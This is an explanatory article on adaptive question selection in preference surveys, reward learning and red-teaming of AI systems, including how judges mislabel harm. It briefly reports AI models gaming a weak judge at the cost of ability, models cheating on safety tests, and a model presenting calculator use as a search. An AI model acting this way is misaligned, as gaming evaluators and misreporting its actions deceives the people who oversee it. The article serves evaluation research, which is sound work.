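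This is a clear advantage with human answers, but the test could not reveal some relevant problems. The students had answered in a different order, so an adaptive sequence could not have influenced their answers. The target was also the same formula's estimate from all 140 answers, so if the formula is wrong, getting close to that estimate sooner doesn't mean describing the person better. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which real people respond to both adaptive and random comparisons.

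#### Checks against a wrong utility formula

Chapman and colleagues tested how DOSE performs when it chooses questions with the wrong formula. They simulated 10,000 people who followed the formula above, but DOSE used an exponential utility curve instead. It ranked people by loss aversion as accurately as with the right formula, with a correlation of 0.90 between true and estimated values. For risk aversion, the correlation fell only from 0.79 to 0.75. When the researchers reanalyzed the same answers with the right formula, the estimates were about as accurate as if DOSE had used it from the start.

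They also asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults ten adaptive questions each about gambles with real money. An estimated 53% were loss tolerant, a far larger share than in most laboratory studies. Two other formulas gave shares between 46% and 53%, so this finding does not depend on one formula.

These checks are reassuring about moderate errors in the shape of the curve. But all three formulas assume that people have fixed preferences and judge each gamble by its possible gains and losses. The gambles were also deliberately simple, with two equally likely outcomes and an easily calculated expected value. Someone choosing between patients can draw on many more considerations, and the formula may omit some of them.

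The raw choices provide a useful check that does not require an exact curve. Many participants chose gambles with a negative expected value over a certain payoff of zero, which loss-averse people should not do. But adaptive selection makes even the raw choices harder to interpret, because DOSE offered very unfavorable gambles only to people who had already accepted unfavorable ones. The high acceptance rates for the worst gambles therefore do not describe the population.

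About six months later, 1,465 of the participants took the survey again. The correlation between their first and second DOSE estimates was 0.40 for loss aversion and 0.45 for risk aversion, compared with 0.26 and 0.29 for two price lists that measured risk aversion. These higher correlations suggest that DOSE reduced measurement error. They are still low enough that some preferences may really have changed, and a model that assumes preferences are fixed within a session cannot measure how much of the remaining variation comes from such changes. A later paper, *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024), reports that DOSE estimates in simulations are about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

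### Answering to get better offers

Researchers often pay participants according to one or more of their choices, picked at random, to encourage honest answers. A false answer can only lead to a worse payment when the list of questions is fixed, but it can also lead to better offers later when the questions depend on earlier answers.

Suppose a person would trade a 50% chance of $10 for $3.50 in cash. A simple adaptive procedure offers $4 instead of the gamble, then lowers the offer to $2 if the person accepts or raises it to $6 if the person refuses. One of the two choices determines the payment.

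| Strategy | First choice | Second choice | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Takes $4 | Keeps the gamble (worth $3.50) | $3.75 |
| Strategic | Keeps the gamble (worth $3.50) | Takes $6 | $4.75 |

The strategic person gains a dollar on average. The procedure estimates that the gamble is worth between $4 and $6 to them, so a clearly risk-averse person looks almost indifferent to risk. The respondent model assumes that each answer depends only on the two options on offer, so it cannot represent this behavior. More questions would not necessarily correct the error, since the person has the same reason to answer strategically until the last few.

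Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive designs generally don't guarantee that participants do best by answering honestly, but they consider this a minor concern in practice. That seems reasonable for a ten-question survey, because to gain by lying, a participant would have to know how the procedure picks its questions and plan several steps ahead. But people who take many similar surveys could learn how the questions are picked, and software could plan their answers. To avoid delays between questions, Toubia and colleagues calculated every possible sequence in advance and stored the results in tables, the larger of which has more than a million rows. They offer the tables to other researchers on request, and a participant with a copy could look up which false answers lead to the best offers.

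## What happens when an AI system chooses which comparisons people judge?

A developer who trains a chatbot or a robot on people's judgments can usually generate far more pairs of outputs than people have time to compare. The developer can show raters a random sample of the pairs, or use *active reward learning*, in which the learning system picks the pairs that look most useful. This resembles an adaptive preference survey, but the developer then trains the system to score as highly as possible on the reward it has inferred, so an error in the estimate becomes an error in how the system behaves.

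### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods use the logistic choice model with a reward r in place of utility and β set to 1, so the probability of choosing option a over option b depends only on the difference in their rewards, r(a) − r(b). In robotics, r is often a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the procedure keeps a posterior over the weights. For a chatbot, r is usually a neural network that scores an answer to a given prompt. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot itself on the comparisons, using the probabilities it assigns to its own answers in place of a separate reward model.

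### Three rules for picking a pair

*Volume removal* picks the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards. For two options, its score is 1 − P(a)² − P(b)², where P(a) and P(b) are the predicted probabilities of each choice, averaged over the posterior. The score is highest, at 0.5, when the two choices are equally likely. *Uncertainty sampling* uses only the current best estimate and picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, like the near-tie method in preference surveys. A third rule picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.

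Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical options. The earlier example of types L and H shows why. The percentages are the chances that an L and an H pick the first option.

| Pair | L | H | Volume removal | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choice for both types | 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
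| Weakly related to type | 50% | 70% | 0.48 | 0.03 bits |
| Two copies of one option | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |

An even prediction can reflect either uncertainty about what the person wants or an estimate that the person is indifferent. Volume removal doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does uncertainty sampling, since identical options have a gap of zero. Information gain separates them by subtracting the uncertainty about the person's answer that would remain if their reward were known.

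Even when the options differ, people may be unable to answer the question. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally plausible. Volume removal splits that range in half by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. The rule had still worked well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the search getting stuck on other, more informative pairs before it reached the best-scoring one.

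Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on 15 people in simulated driving and tossing tasks and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. People rated the information-based questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions. The study with people did not test random questions, but in simulations, information-based questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person, which it uses to predict which questions are easy.

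Information gain has another limitation even when the model of the human is right. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that it treats every parameter as equally worth learning, although some affect very few decisions. It also doesn't account for where the developer will use the reward, which matters if people judge simulated behavior and the robot then works in a real kitchen. Their alternative picks the question whose answer is expected to bring the plausible rewards closest to agreement about the situations where the reward will be used. It beat information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer to a new setting. Their method still assumes that some setting of the parameters predicts people's answers about as well as their true reward would.

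### An attribute the model lacks

Suppose raters compare a chatbot's answers, and the reward model scores only accuracy, which has a true weight of 1. The raters also value warmth, and in every pair the less accurate answer is warmer by an amount worth 0.5 on the reward scale.

| Accuracy gap | Predicted share choosing the more accurate answer | Actual share | Weight learned from such pairs alone |
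|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% | −1.5 |

When the accuracy gap between two answers is 2, warmth makes raters less likely to choose the more accurate one, but 82% still would. When the gap is 0.2, warmth outweighs accuracy and 57% choose the less accurate answer. A model fitted only to pairs this close implies that raters dislike accuracy, and it predicts that only 5% of them would choose the more accurate answer when the gap is 2. Collecting more judgments on close pairs would only increase the model's confidence in this error.

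Uncertainty sampling leads to this result. With a single attribute, the pair with the smallest difference in accuracy is the closest to a tie whatever the estimated weight is, so the procedure always selects it. A mild preference for close pairs would do much less harm, because each answer to a close pair gives little information about the weight. An even mix of the two kinds gives an estimated weight of 0.71, and the estimate turns negative only when close pairs make up about 98% of the questions.

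Random noise could not have this effect. A rater who sometimes presses the wrong button pulls the agreement rate toward 50%, but not below it unless they press the wrong button more often than the right one. Information gain also discounts noise that the model includes, because it subtracts the person's own expected uncertainty. It does not discount warmth, because warmth is not in the model and so affects neither of the two terms that the rule compares.

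In this example, information gain would still do better than uncertainty sampling, for an unrelated reason. A pair with an accuracy gap of 2 carries about 42 times as much information about the weight as a pair with a gap of 0.2, so the rule would choose the wide gaps and estimate the weight as 0.75. With several attributes, it tends to choose pairs in which large differences nearly cancel. Suppose the model also scores brevity, with a true weight of 1, and one answer is ahead by 2 on accuracy and behind by 1.8 on brevity. The total gap is again 0.2, and warmth again reverses the majority. If the accuracy weight is already known, the estimated weight of brevity rises from 1 to 1.28. This error is smaller than the one produced by a gap of 0.2 in accuracy alone, because the difference in brevity is large enough for a modest change in its weight to absorb the missing 0.5.

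An omitted attribute causes this harm when it consistently opposes the modeled one. If the warmer answer were the more accurate one half the time, the agreement rates would be 87% and 55%, almost exactly as predicted, and warmth would act like a little extra noise. A large neural network that reads the whole answer could in principle learn about warmth, but it can't represent things the text doesn't show, such as whether the rater checked the facts.

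### How sensitive is the inferred reward?

Researchers have studied how much a wrong model of human behavior distorts the reward a system infers from that behavior, mostly for demonstrations rather than comparisons. In this setting, called inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs a task and the system infers what the person was trying to achieve. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behavior are widely known to be wrong in most applications, yet few people had examined the consequences. None of the results in this literature involves a learner that chooses its own questions.

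*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a worst case and a reassuring bound. In the worst case, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person's behavior is distorted at exactly the actions in the data, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

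Their bound says that, on average over data sets,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL(real behavior ‖ assumed behavior)

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the reward parameters. The proof requires c to be positive everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward of an option must never make a person who already prefers it switch away. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

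The average in the bound covers the situations that the demonstrator actually visits. For comparisons, it would cover the questions asked, and there the choice of questions comes in. The same inequality holds in the warmth example:

| Accuracy gap | KL divergence | c | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.0098 | 6.3 | 6.25 |

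The model describes answers to the close pairs less well, and those answers constrain the weight about 40 times less, so a small misfit in probabilities becomes a large error in the reward. A guarantee that the error is proportional to the misfit is therefore less reassuring when the questions are less informative. A selection rule that concentrates on pairs the model describes badly also produces a mild version of the worst-case coincidence, even without an adversary.

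Hong and colleagues found encouraging evidence from people. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers shifted the assumed model toward the imitation of real play, the error in the inferred location shrank, with no sign that a small mismatch between the model and real play caused a large error.

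Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They derive the exact conditions under which data can depart from an assumed model of behavior without pushing the error in the inferred reward above a given level, and they find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The two papers are consistent, because Hong and colleagues also prove a worst-case result and are optimistic only under the extra condition. More experiments are needed to determine which paper better describes an ordinary rater, since ten people playing one game provide little evidence.

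#### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a different error, in which the system is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

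In simulated demonstrations in four small grid worlds, the effect depended heavily on how the robot was wrong about the person's options. The error was neutral on average if the person would make the same choice from the real set of options as from the set the robot assumed, and the two sets were equally likely to be the other way round. Gains and losses then cancel exactly. The worst results came when the robot believed the best option was available to the person but it wasn't, and each set also contained options missing from the other. The loss could then be ten times as large as in the other harmful cases. At the extreme, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of the true reward.

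Asking people to compare two options removes most of this problem because, as Freedman and colleagues note, the set of options is then just the two shown. The error can return if the rater overlooks part of an option, such as by reading only the first paragraph of a long answer.

### Active and random pairs for language models

The case for close pairs is strongest when the goal is to predict which answer people prefer in every pair, because close pairs are the hardest to predict. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) builds on this idea with a rule that subtracts the size of the estimated gap between two answers from the gap's margin of error, then selects the pair with the largest result. Once it is clear which answer people prefer, the pair gets no more questions, even if the size of the gap is still very uncertain.

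Their theory shows how many answers this can save. Suppose there are d attributes, each tested by its own pair, and every gap is 1 except one, which is a small ε. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 attributes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proofs assume a "realizable" setting, in which some parameter value reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly. If an omitted attribute opposes the modeled one, the gaps it can reverse are the smallest ones, which is where the rule concentrates its queries. But Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on real choices between a chatbot's answers, which people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model. Over 50 runs, their rule predicted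 held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other active rules, though plain uncertainty sampling started slowly and later came close. Because real raters' choices need not fit the model, these results are good evidence that a near-tie rule can withstand ordinary misfit, at least within the query budgets tested.

Zhao and Jun's other algorithm uses the remedy described for staircases. It picks pairs adaptively, then asks the raters about all of those pairs again and fits the final model only to the new answers. They repeat the questions because the formula for the margin of error is valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers being analyzed.

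Other studies comparing active with random selection favor random selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current version of the model writes the answers to be compared. Other AI models judged the answers. The active rule first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated gap. This second step is the reverse of uncertainty sampling. *CoAct* (2026) describes the more usual rule for language models, which sends out the pairs where the model is least certain which answer is preferred.

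Oh and colleagues measured the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the answer the model gave before this training. Active selection gave no consistent advantage on this measure, and each round took about 20.2 times as long. The clearest benefit of active selection was stability in the most fragile model, Gemma-2B. Training that model for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy rose by 0.1 points with the first judge and fell by 0.4 with the second. Stronger models showed much smaller differences.

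The same experiments show why the judge's approval is a poor measure of success. With a weak judge, some models learned to produce answers the judge preferred and won more than 90% of comparisons, while their benchmark accuracy dropped by over ten points. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in the harmlessness task, random selection led to more wins and active selection preserved more general ability, so neither was better overall.

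Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it most of what it can learn. This is plausible, but they tested only one active rule and no large models. Because that rule prefers pairs with wide gaps, their results don't show what would happen with close pairs. They also measured a different outcome from Zhao and Jun. One paper measures how well a reward model predicts choices, and the other measures how a language model behaves after training. Zhao and Jun call the link between the two an open question.

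Random selection also did better in a related task, finding out which of two language models people prefer overall. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tested one rule that favors prompts on which the preference is most uncertain and another that favors prompts on which the two models' answers share the least wording. Both consistently did worse than choosing prompts uniformly at random. The overall preference is an average over all prompts, so a random sample represents it by design, and neither rule was good at identifying informative prompts.

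### Language models that ask the questions

A language model can also act as the interviewer. It can put questions in ordinary language, and it can serve as its own respondent model by predicting how a particular kind of person would answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, turn this into a procedure that maximizes expected information gain. Before each question, the language model does the following:

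1. It lists varied guesses about the person, such as short descriptions of their taste in films, and discards any that conflict with the answers so far.
2. It proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question and each guess, it predicts the probability of every answer.
4. It calculates the expected information gain from these probabilities, treating the remaining guesses as equally likely, and asks the question with the highest value.

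*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes such methods from rules of thumb by their explicit model of how answers arise. This model helps the procedure avoid pointless questions. If the aim is to identify a celebrity, the answer to "Do they prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is very unpredictable, but it would remain so even if one knew who the celebrity was. Earlier methods mostly assumed that the guess determines the answer, so they couldn't distinguish such a question from a useful one, and volume removal has the same flaw.

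Choudhury and colleagues tested the procedure on 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories and a second language model giving the answers. The table shows how often the questioner had identified the target by the end of the game when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played both roles.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply asking the model for a good question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
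| Choosing the question that splits the guesses most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without discarding inconsistent guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows how poorly the language model tracks evidence by itself. It tends to settle too early on a few famous names and can propose people whom the answers have already ruled out. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the target was a man associated with civil rights, but its guesses still included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. A procedure that calculated information gain from such beliefs would choose questions that distinguish between the wrong candidates.

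Discarding guesses solves that problem but creates a smaller one. The procedure drops any guess that gives a recorded answer a probability below some threshold, and it checks every new guess against the whole record. One careless or unusual answer can therefore exclude the correct guess for the rest of the session, whereas Bayes' rule would only make that guess less probable. If 5% of a person's answers are nearly impossible under the model, the chance of at least one such answer is 23% in five questions and 64% in twenty. Choudhury and colleagues chose the threshold with this trade-off in mind.

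BED-LLM was also tested under a kind of misspecification, with different language models asking and answering the questions. It kept its advantage in 20 Questions. In a second task, the questioner asked each of 200 simulated users five questions, then recommended ten films for that user to rate. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from simple prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the user were different models.

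This is useful evidence of robustness to moderate mismatch. But no person answered any of the questions, and two language models trained on much the same text may well agree with each other more than either agrees with a real film-goer. Real users also misread questions, lose interest and change their minds, which a simulated user with a fixed written profile rarely does.

### Questions aimed at what earlier teaching missed

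In the most recent work, the system tries to identify where its model of the person is unreliable and asks about that. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot that has already watched a person demonstrate a task. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The standard approach assumes the demonstrations accurately reflect what the person wants, so the robot starts with a misleading estimate of how much distance from people matters and uses its first questions to correct it.

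Merker and colleagues use an existing method to sort the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its estimates for the first group, discards its estimates for the second, and assumes that the weights in the third are near zero. Almost all the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so when the robot chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it asks about those features.

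In two simulated tasks, this improved the quality of the robot's preferred movements by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features improved less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

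The robot can also explain a question by telling the person which feature it is unsure about and asking them to focus on it. In a study with 12 people who each answered ten questions per task, the corrected starting point and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier with an explanation. The test was favorable because the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and told participants the true objectives. In the simulations, where the robot had to work out the list itself, it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded good evidence and had to learn from a worse starting point until new answers replaced what it had lost.

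The method can correct a bad starting estimate, but only for features on a fixed list. If the list omits something that matters, as the chatbot's reward model omitted warmth, the method can't mark it as neglected and won't choose questions to learn about it.

Explanations can also introduce errors. After asking the person to focus on one feature, the robot interprets the answer as if the person had ignored all the others. In simulations where people did ignore them, explanations helped at first but could leave the robot worse off later, because it no longer learned from its questions how to balance the neglected feature against the rest. If the person disregards the request, the robot makes a different error, because the other features they still care about become omitted attributes. One participant in the study wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and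 another liked balancing the features for themselves.

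## What can adaptive red-teaming show about an AI system?

*Red-teaming* is a search for inputs that make an AI system fail, for example by helping with a crime or deceiving its user. Here the AI system is the respondent. The search is adaptive when the tester, who may be a person or another AI model, uses earlier results to choose the next input. Developers use red-teaming mainly to find problems they can fix, but they also report the results as evidence of how safe a system is. As a measurement of safety, red-teaming can mislead if the tester mispredicts how the system will respond or if the judge misclassifies its responses.

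The searcher's prediction serves as the respondent model. It can be a tester's hunch about which topics cause trouble, or a program such as OpenAI's LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. The judge is the person or classifier that labels an output as a failure or not. People can't read millions of outputs, so the judge is often an AI model used as a proxy for human opinion of harm. If the prediction is wrong, the search tries the wrong inputs. Mistakes by the judge also introduce errors into the results that guide the search.

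AI systems are easier to question than people in one respect, because a tester can ask the same question a thousand times, each time in a new conversation. Unless the system keeps a memory between conversations, no answer affects the next.

### What one failure proves

If a tester finds an input that leads a system to give dangerous help, and a competent person confirms that the help is dangerous, this shows that the system can fail. This is true however the tester found the input, so a search guided by a badly wrong respondent model can still reveal a real failure, although it may take longer.

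Claims about how often the system fails, or about whether the search has covered the important kinds of failure, by contrast, concern inputs that nobody has tested, so they need some assumption that connects the tested inputs to the rest. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI makes a related distinction between whether a model can plausibly produce a capability and questions about how robust the safeguards are and how models compare.

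When an adaptive search finds no failures, the result is hard to interpret. If a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random from real use and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in real use is below 0.3%. Testing 1,000 inputs picked by an adaptive search gives no such limit, because the search may have missed the inputs that cause failures.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's use concerns risky topics, on which it fails 20% of the time, and that it fails 0.1% of the time on everything else. A search that has discovered this takes 90% of its tests from the risky topics. The share of tests that end in failure is

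0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.1% ≈ 18%

but the failure rate in use is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

The raw figure is 60 times too high only because selected inputs were treated as typical. The searcher's prediction was right, and the judge made no mistakes.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in ordinary machine learning. The inputs on which a model is least certain tend to be harder than average, so a test that concentrates on them overstates the error rate, especially if the model is overconfident. The paper treats this bias as far more harmful in testing than in training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) found that the bias can even help when training large neural networks on little data.

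The remedy is to weight each result by the input's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. Each risky test then counts as 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, and each of the others counts as 0.99/0.1, or 9.9. In 1,000 tests, the risky topics produce 180 failures, which count as 2. The other 100 tests produce 0.1 failures on average, which count as 0.99. The total is 2.99 per 1,000, which is the failure rate in real use. This idea predates chatbots; for example, the 2008 paper *Importance Weighted Active Learning* used such weights to correct the sampling bias in training classifiers.

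When the tester takes M inputs without repeats from a list of N, Farquhar and colleagues give these weights:

estimated rate = (1/M) · Σ vₘ · yₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1]

Here yₘ is 1 if the mth test ended in failure and 0 otherwise, and qₘ is the probability that the procedure would pick that input at that step. Purely random picking makes every weight 1. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average even when each pick depends on all the earlier results. A poor prediction of the system by the searcher therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the procedure records its selection probabilities.

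The noise can be considerable. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 tests in the chatbot example.

| Share of tests on the risky topics | Raw failure rate | Weighted estimate, on average | Typical error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random sample) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.055 points |
| 12.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.036 points |
| 90% | 18% | 0.3% | 0.099 points |
| 100% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.004 points |

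Of the first three designs, the search that spends 90% of its tests on risky topics finds the most failures. But it needs about three times as many tests as a random sample to estimate the failure rate equally well, because most of the uncertainty is in the other 99% of use, which it hardly tests. The most precise design spends one test in eight on the risky topics.

#### Inputs that the search could never pick

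In the last row, the search covers only the risky topics. Its weighted estimate is a third too low, but its typical error is too small to raise suspicion. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate falls short by exactly what the excluded inputs contribute to the true average, here 0.1 percentage points. Weighting can't correct this because there are no results from those inputs to weight.

Any procedure that always picks the input with the highest predicted chance of failure has this defect, because every other input has zero probability of being picked at that step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking an input at random with some small probability and following the selection rule otherwise.

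Red-teamers often write and revise their own prompts instead of drawing them from a list, so nobody can say how likely the search was to produce a given prompt or how often users will write it. The correction therefore works for a search through a log of real conversations but not for prompts that a tester makes up, and a failure rate measured on made-up prompts applies only to the search that produced them.

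### Where the search stops looking

Suppose a search runs ten tests on each of twenty topics, then always tests the topic with the highest failure rate so far. If the system fails 5% of the time on some topic, the first ten tests have a 60% chance of showing no failures. The search then won't return to that topic as long as any other topic has produced a failure. Ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, yet a summary of the search could list the topic as one where testers found no failures. For the same reason, errors persist in exam questions that the selection rule neglects.

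Kossen and colleagues recommend predicting failures with a model unlike the one under test. If the tested model predicts its own errors, its predictions always match its answers, so its confident mistakes stay hidden. They found that random forests can help evaluate neural networks, which work quite differently. They studied standard prediction tasks such as image classification, but the concern seems to apply when one language model searches for the failures of another trained on much the same text.

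Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimized search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones because it varies the wrong part of the input or gets stuck. There is some contrary evidence from OpenAI, which built adversarial tests from failures it had observed during internal use of a long-running model, and reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behavior in production. Those tests were relevant to actual use from the outset because they started from real incidents, but we cannot assume the same of an open-ended search.

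### When the judge is wrong

Suppose that 0.1% of a system's outputs are failures, and that a judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless outputs. The judge classifies 99% of outputs correctly, but among 100,000 outputs it flags 100 failures and 999 harmless outputs, so 91% of its flags are errors.

A search that follows the judge's flags amplifies the judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of outputs about crime fiction, a topic on which the system never fails. On medical questions, the system fails 1% of the time and the judge wrongly flags another 1%. Crime fiction then produces more than twice as many flags, so the search moves there and finds only the judge's mistakes. The search favors topics whose harm the judge overestimates, just as an adaptive exam favors questions whose quality it has overestimated.

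The way testers count successes can add to the problem. Many evaluations count a request as a success if the judge flags any of its outputs. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a harmless request has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once after 100 outputs, and a 99% chance after 500.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit, suggests that such errors are common in practice. Its researchers ran several search methods against four open models and kept 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People then rated each output and judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. This standard was generous because it counted partial compliance with a harmful request as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked.

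The audit also found no clear increase in how harmful people judged the outputs to be as the searches went on. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false flags. This is what one would expect if the searches partly select for the judge's errors.

Four other judges did little better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. They would probably do better on a random sample, because the first judge had flagged every output in this set, which left out most of the easy harmless cases, such as plain refusals. But a search that follows a judge's flags produces this kind of difficult case. The audit can't show how many failures the first judge missed, because people didn't check the outputs it had passed.

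Asking several judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. The audit recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request before counting it as a success. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, it takes about twelve flags to be 95% sure that at least one is real, but shared blind spots make independence doubtful. The audit also proposes keeping only the 41 kinds of request that are easiest to judge. This raises average accuracy to 70%, but a test limited to those kinds provides no evidence about the others.

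Judges also miss failures. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of the outputs in a test set, and the share of harmful outputs that judges missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. A system can therefore look safer just because its outputs are written in a different style.

#### Correcting for a known error rate

If a tester knows that the judge flags a share s of failures and a share e of harmless outputs, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

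true rate = (flag rate − e) / (s − e)

In the example above, the flag rate is 1.1%, e is 1% and s is 100%, which gives an estimated true rate of 0.1%. This estimate depends heavily on e. If the tester believes e is 0.9%, the estimate rises to 0.2%, and if the tester believes e is 1.1%, it falls to zero. For rare failures, the tester would have to know the judge's error rate far more precisely than a small set of human labels allows, and that error rate would have to stay the same across systems and topics.

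The standard for judging red-teaming results often varies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a May 2026 study, found that how much AI judges disagree depends on the kind of harm and the criterion they apply. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, published in February 2026, eight researchers described checking results by hand, but they chose their raters in different ways and had no common standard.

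One honest response is to report a bound instead of a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automatic monitor to count AI models' attempts to cheat on its tests. It revised the monitor to reduce false flags, estimated the miss rate from examples of cheating that people had identified, and described its counts as lower bounds, which is correct only if few false flags remain.

### Forecasting failures in real use

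OpenAI has directly compared a random sample of conversations with a selected set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a uniform sample of real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the final answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. AI graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior.

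The researchers looked at cases in which the rate of some misbehavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the selected prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing would. One reason may be regression to the mean. A model's failure on a selected prompt was partly due to chance, so even an unchanged model would tend to do better on that prompt the second time.

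The random sample also led to poor forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 of calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, not to the choice of conversations. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change, though they were more accurate than that assumption where the rates had changed a lot. The same AI graders measured both the forecast and the outcome, so close agreement shows that the sample was good but can't confirm that the graders were right.

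Random sampling can also miss rare behavior. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million, so OpenAI still considers red-teaming necessary for rare and severe failures.

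#### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues try to get below this floor without an adaptive search. They give a system many queries from one source and estimate the probability that each one produces the unwanted behavior, which is informative even if no failure occurs. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries, converting each probability p into the score −log(−log p) and assuming that the highest score rises by a constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

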